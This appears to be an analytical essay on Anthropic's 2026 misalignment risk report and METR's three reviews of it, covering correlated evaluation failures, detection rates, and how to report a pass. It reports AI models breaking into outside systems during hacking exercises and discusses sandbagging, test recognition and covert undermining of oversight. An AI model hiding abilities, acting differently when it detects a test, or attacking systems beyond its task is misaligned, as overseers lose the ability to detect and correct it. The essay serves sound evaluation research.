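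Claim 1 supports most of the others. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to "intentionally undermine the various oversight mechanisms" that the company relies on. If models lack this ability, the fact that nobody has seen severe misalignment is good evidence that they aren't severely misaligned. But a misaligned model with this ability could have the same clean record as a safe one.

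Anthropic lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly as models grow. Any of the first three could let an unsafe model pass the assessment, so Anthropic has in effect said that its detection rate could be lower than it thinks.

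Anthropic also published the report before reviewing the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's test in which Mythos 5 attacked outside systems. It released its own assessment of that incident in October.

### How several weak tests combine

Anthropic combines two judgements of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" into an overall judgement of "very unlikely". This is reasonable if the four lines of evidence would fail in different circumstances, but much less so if one hidden fault could undermine all four.

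If two tests each miss 40% of unsafe models, the pair misses 16% when their misses are independent and 40% when both miss the same models. Most real pairs probably fall in between.

Suppose that a share *h* of unsafe models escapes every test for a common reason, such as recognising that it is in a test. Each test also misses a share *m* of the remaining unsafe models, independently of the other tests. The share that gets past all *k* tests is then:

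P(all miss) = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m*^*k*

In each row below, *m* is set so that a single test still misses 40% of unsafe models.

| Escape every test (*h*) | Missed by 1 test | By 2 tests | By 4 tests | By 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 16% | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 20.3% | 20.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Adding more tests of the same kind can't bring the joint miss rate below *h*, the share of unsafe models that pass every such test. If the prior chance that the model is unsafe is 20% and safe models always pass, four independent passes would cut that chance to 0.6%. If a fifth of unsafe models pass every such test, the same four passes would cut it only to 4.8%. The evaluators would then learn more from one new test that catches some of those models than from ten more of the same kind.

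One reason different tests miss the same models is that they share a grader. If the same language model labels the runs in two tests, any kind of sabotage it can't recognise will pass both. Developers often use their own models as graders, and Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A flaw common to Claude models could therefore affect the model under test, its grader and a reviewer of the argument.

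Tests that share scenarios can also miss the same behaviour. None of Anthropic's earlier tests of Mythos 5 resembled the exercises in the hacking incidents, so they would all have missed the behaviour, however good their graders were.

Evaluation awareness may be the hardest of these to remove because a model that detects one artificial scenario will probably detect others. Changing the graders wouldn't help, and new scenarios would help only if the model were less likely to detect that they are artificial.

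Three of Anthropic's four lines of evidence rely on Claim 1: the alignment assessment, the record of earlier models, and the argument about training. The record depends on Anthropic having been able to notice misalignment in those models, and the argument about training assumes that signs would have appeared during training. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models are more independent, because they test how easily misalignment arises and how visible it is. But Anthropic says it has been less confident in these experiments since an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

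Evaluators can measure how often two tests miss the same models by running both on a set of models with planted faults. Suppose each test misses 20 of 50 such models. If the misses were independent, both tests would miss about eight of the same models. If both miss 16, the second test has caught only four of the 20 that the first one missed, or 20%, compared with 60% of the full set. The planted faults should include concealment and narrow triggers, since easy faults may make the tests look more independent than they are.

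Requiring a model to pass several independent tests also raises the overall false alarm rate. If a model must pass four such tests, and each wrongly fails 5% of safe models, about 19% of safe models will fail at least one. Developers then need a good way to investigate failures, or they may get into the habit of explaining them away.

### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment argument for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of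 risk.

This case is similar to the phone agent that couldn't read the screen. Low capability is a good reason to call the present risk low, but it gives little reason to expect the next model to be safe, and METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast.

METR questions how often the methods would detect a dangerous model. If Anthropic would probably have reported "low" for a more dangerous model too, readers learn little from that rating. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

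Anthropic could fairly reply that it never claimed certainty, and that its own list of limitations includes many of the same points. Both organisations concluded that the risk was low, but they disagree about which evidence supports that conclusion. The disagreement will matter once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, because Anthropic could then cite another clean assessment, while METR's main reason for calling the risk low would no longer apply.

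Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can mislead readers in the same way as reporting only the tests that a model passed, though in this case Anthropic allowed a critical review to be published.

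### What changed over three reviews

METR had reviewed two earlier versions of Anthropic's case. The comparison shows which objections the company dealt with and which came back.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Very low but not negligible | Low, as a best guess |
| Main doubt | The model might have misaligned thoughts that it doesn't write down | The alignment assessment might miss misbehaviour | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
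| Evidence METR used | Unredacted report, sample audit data, staff interviews and written answers | Unredacted report, other company materials and METR's own tests | The internal report |

Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk case for Opus 4 made three main claims: the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. The reviewers objected that a simple thought, such as "this is a test", might need no written reasoning, so a model could act on it without writing it down. They thought this unlikely in Opus 4, given its limited abilities and their experience with earlier models.

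Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic had argued that a scheming model would gain little by looking unreliable, because people would then give it less access and fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that such a model might have reason to hide its abilities, or mislead researchers about the trend, while it waited for a better opportunity.

By March 2026, the main dispute was over the alignment assessment itself. METR questioned its "sensitivity", or detection rate. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. An audit that missed these faults may have missed others too. METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

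A clean record depends on where people have looked. In January 2026, before that review, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a hacking exercise. Anthropic didn't find the incident until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access. The incident doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but neither organisation knew of it at the time.

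Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 51%. The four also came from exercises built by one company, so finding them is little evidence that the search would find other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic considers the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and reports that the models never tried to conceal them.

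Some of the gaps METR identified have narrowed. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to make clearer which evidence its conclusion depended on. Anthropic's February 2026 report separated prior expectations from the alignment assessment, and the August report gave each line of evidence its own sub-claim and strength. Anthropic now also lists covert capabilities and evaluation awareness among its remaining limitations.

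The doubt about detection appears in all three reviews. It matters more now because the case for safety relies less on the model's limited capability. In 2025, the first of Anthropic's main claims was that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. The eight claims in August do not include this one, although limited capability still supports Claim 4.

METR's harsher wording in October 2026 doesn't prove that Anthropic's case had got worse, because the reviewers had less evidence than in 2025, when they could question staff and read sample data from the audit. Better access might have made them either more or less confident.

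### A form for reporting a pass

Evaluators can record the main facts about a pass on a one-page form. The right-hand column shows the form completed for Claim 3. The error rates come from the overt-saboteur trial because that trial tested a light version of Anthropic's audit.

| Item | What to report | Claim 3 of the August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Behaviour, setting, models and date | Severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely in Mythos 5 and Model 2, as of 15 July 2026 |
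| Rate ruled out | The highest rate of misbehaviour that fits the results | Blank |
| Opportunities | Independent situations in which an unsafe model could have acted | Blank |
| Detection rate: open sabotage | Number caught out of number planted, with an interval | 3 of 3 with a human reader (44% to 100%), 1 of 3 without (6% to 79%) |
| Detection rate: concealed goals | The same | Blank |
| Detection rate: narrow triggers | The same | Blank |
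| Detection rate: slightly worse work on purpose | The same | Blank |
| False alarm rate | Safe models failed, with an interval | 0 of 2 (0% to 66%) |
| Recognition of the test | How often, and the effect on behaviour | For Mythos 5 in the UK institute's hacking scenarios, 2% of runs unprompted and 45% of answers when asked; effect blank |
| Overlap | Unsafe models that every test missed | Blank |
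| Selection | Versions tested, and changes made after a fail | Blank |
| Known blind spots | Ways in which an unsafe model could still pass | Covert capabilities, evaluation awareness, hard-to-find context-dependent misalignment, sudden changes with scale |
| Outside review | Who reviewed the claim, and with what access | METR, from the internal report |

Readers can ask Anthropic for the figures left blank, some of which the company may hold privately. The completed rows also need care, because the saboteurs came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the audit may not do as well on a stronger model.

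If a reader starts with a 20% chance that a model is an open saboteur, and safe models always pass, the measured range lowers that chance to between 0% and 12% after a pass. Because the entry for concealed goals is blank, the audit gives no measured reason to change the starting figure for them. Other evidence might, such as experiments on how easily training produces such goals, but the reader should then cite that evidence as the reason.

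A form like this can also create false confidence. It includes only the faults that somebody thought of, and two evaluators could plant faults of very different difficulty under the same heading. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready to verify safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra would rather see investigators produce much more evidence about open questions. That is a good reason to publish the evidence behind each entry, and also a reason to start with precise claims, since an imprecise one would leave the form's first row nearly empty.

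### What the checks cost and what publishing them risks

Much of the form takes little work to fill in. Evaluators already know how many versions they tested, and they can count opportunities and run dummy agents in days or less. The human review in the saboteur trial took two hours for five models. Measuring detection rates for concealed faults takes far more work, because someone has to build models with those faults, confirm that the faults are there and repeat the work as models change. A precise rate requires hundreds of planted faults, but a company could begin with 10 or 20 of each important kind, which is enough to show when an audit misses most of them.

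A rough calculation can show whether another test is worth running. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe after the existing tests, and a new test would catch half of the unsafe models that remain and wrongly fail 5% of safe ones. Write *H* for the harm from releasing an unsafe model, *D* for the cost of delaying a safe one, and *C* for the cost of the test. The test is worth running if:

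0.025 × *H* > *C* + 0.0475 × *D*

If the test is cheap, this holds whenever the harm is more than about twice the loss from the delay, which is almost always true of catastrophic harms. For a minor fault that the developer can fix after release, a long delay may do more harm than the test prevents. The calculation also depends on the 50% figure, so a test that misses the same models as the earlier ones could fail this condition however cheap it is.

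Publishing details of an evaluation has risks that extra testing doesn't. Developers may train later models on published scenarios, and someone who wants to hide a fault could use a list of the faults an audit misses. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two further reasons for withholding information: some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can reduce these risks by publishing error rates and broad types of fault while keeping the scenarios private. The broad types reveal little that researchers haven't already discussed in public.

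In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could examine what the public can't see. It says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This is an improvement on reviewing one document, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Publishing could also let competitors copy safety methods that work. She accepts that some things will stay private, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident did not include its prompts or code.

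The amount of information kept private varies a lot. In 2025, METR found that Anthropic's redactions to the sabotage report were small and, on balance, justified. Anthropic redacted far more of METR's November 2026 study of AI research at the company. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

Readers also need to know whether the missing evidence supports or weakens the safety claim. A reviewer can often tell them this without revealing the evidence. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.
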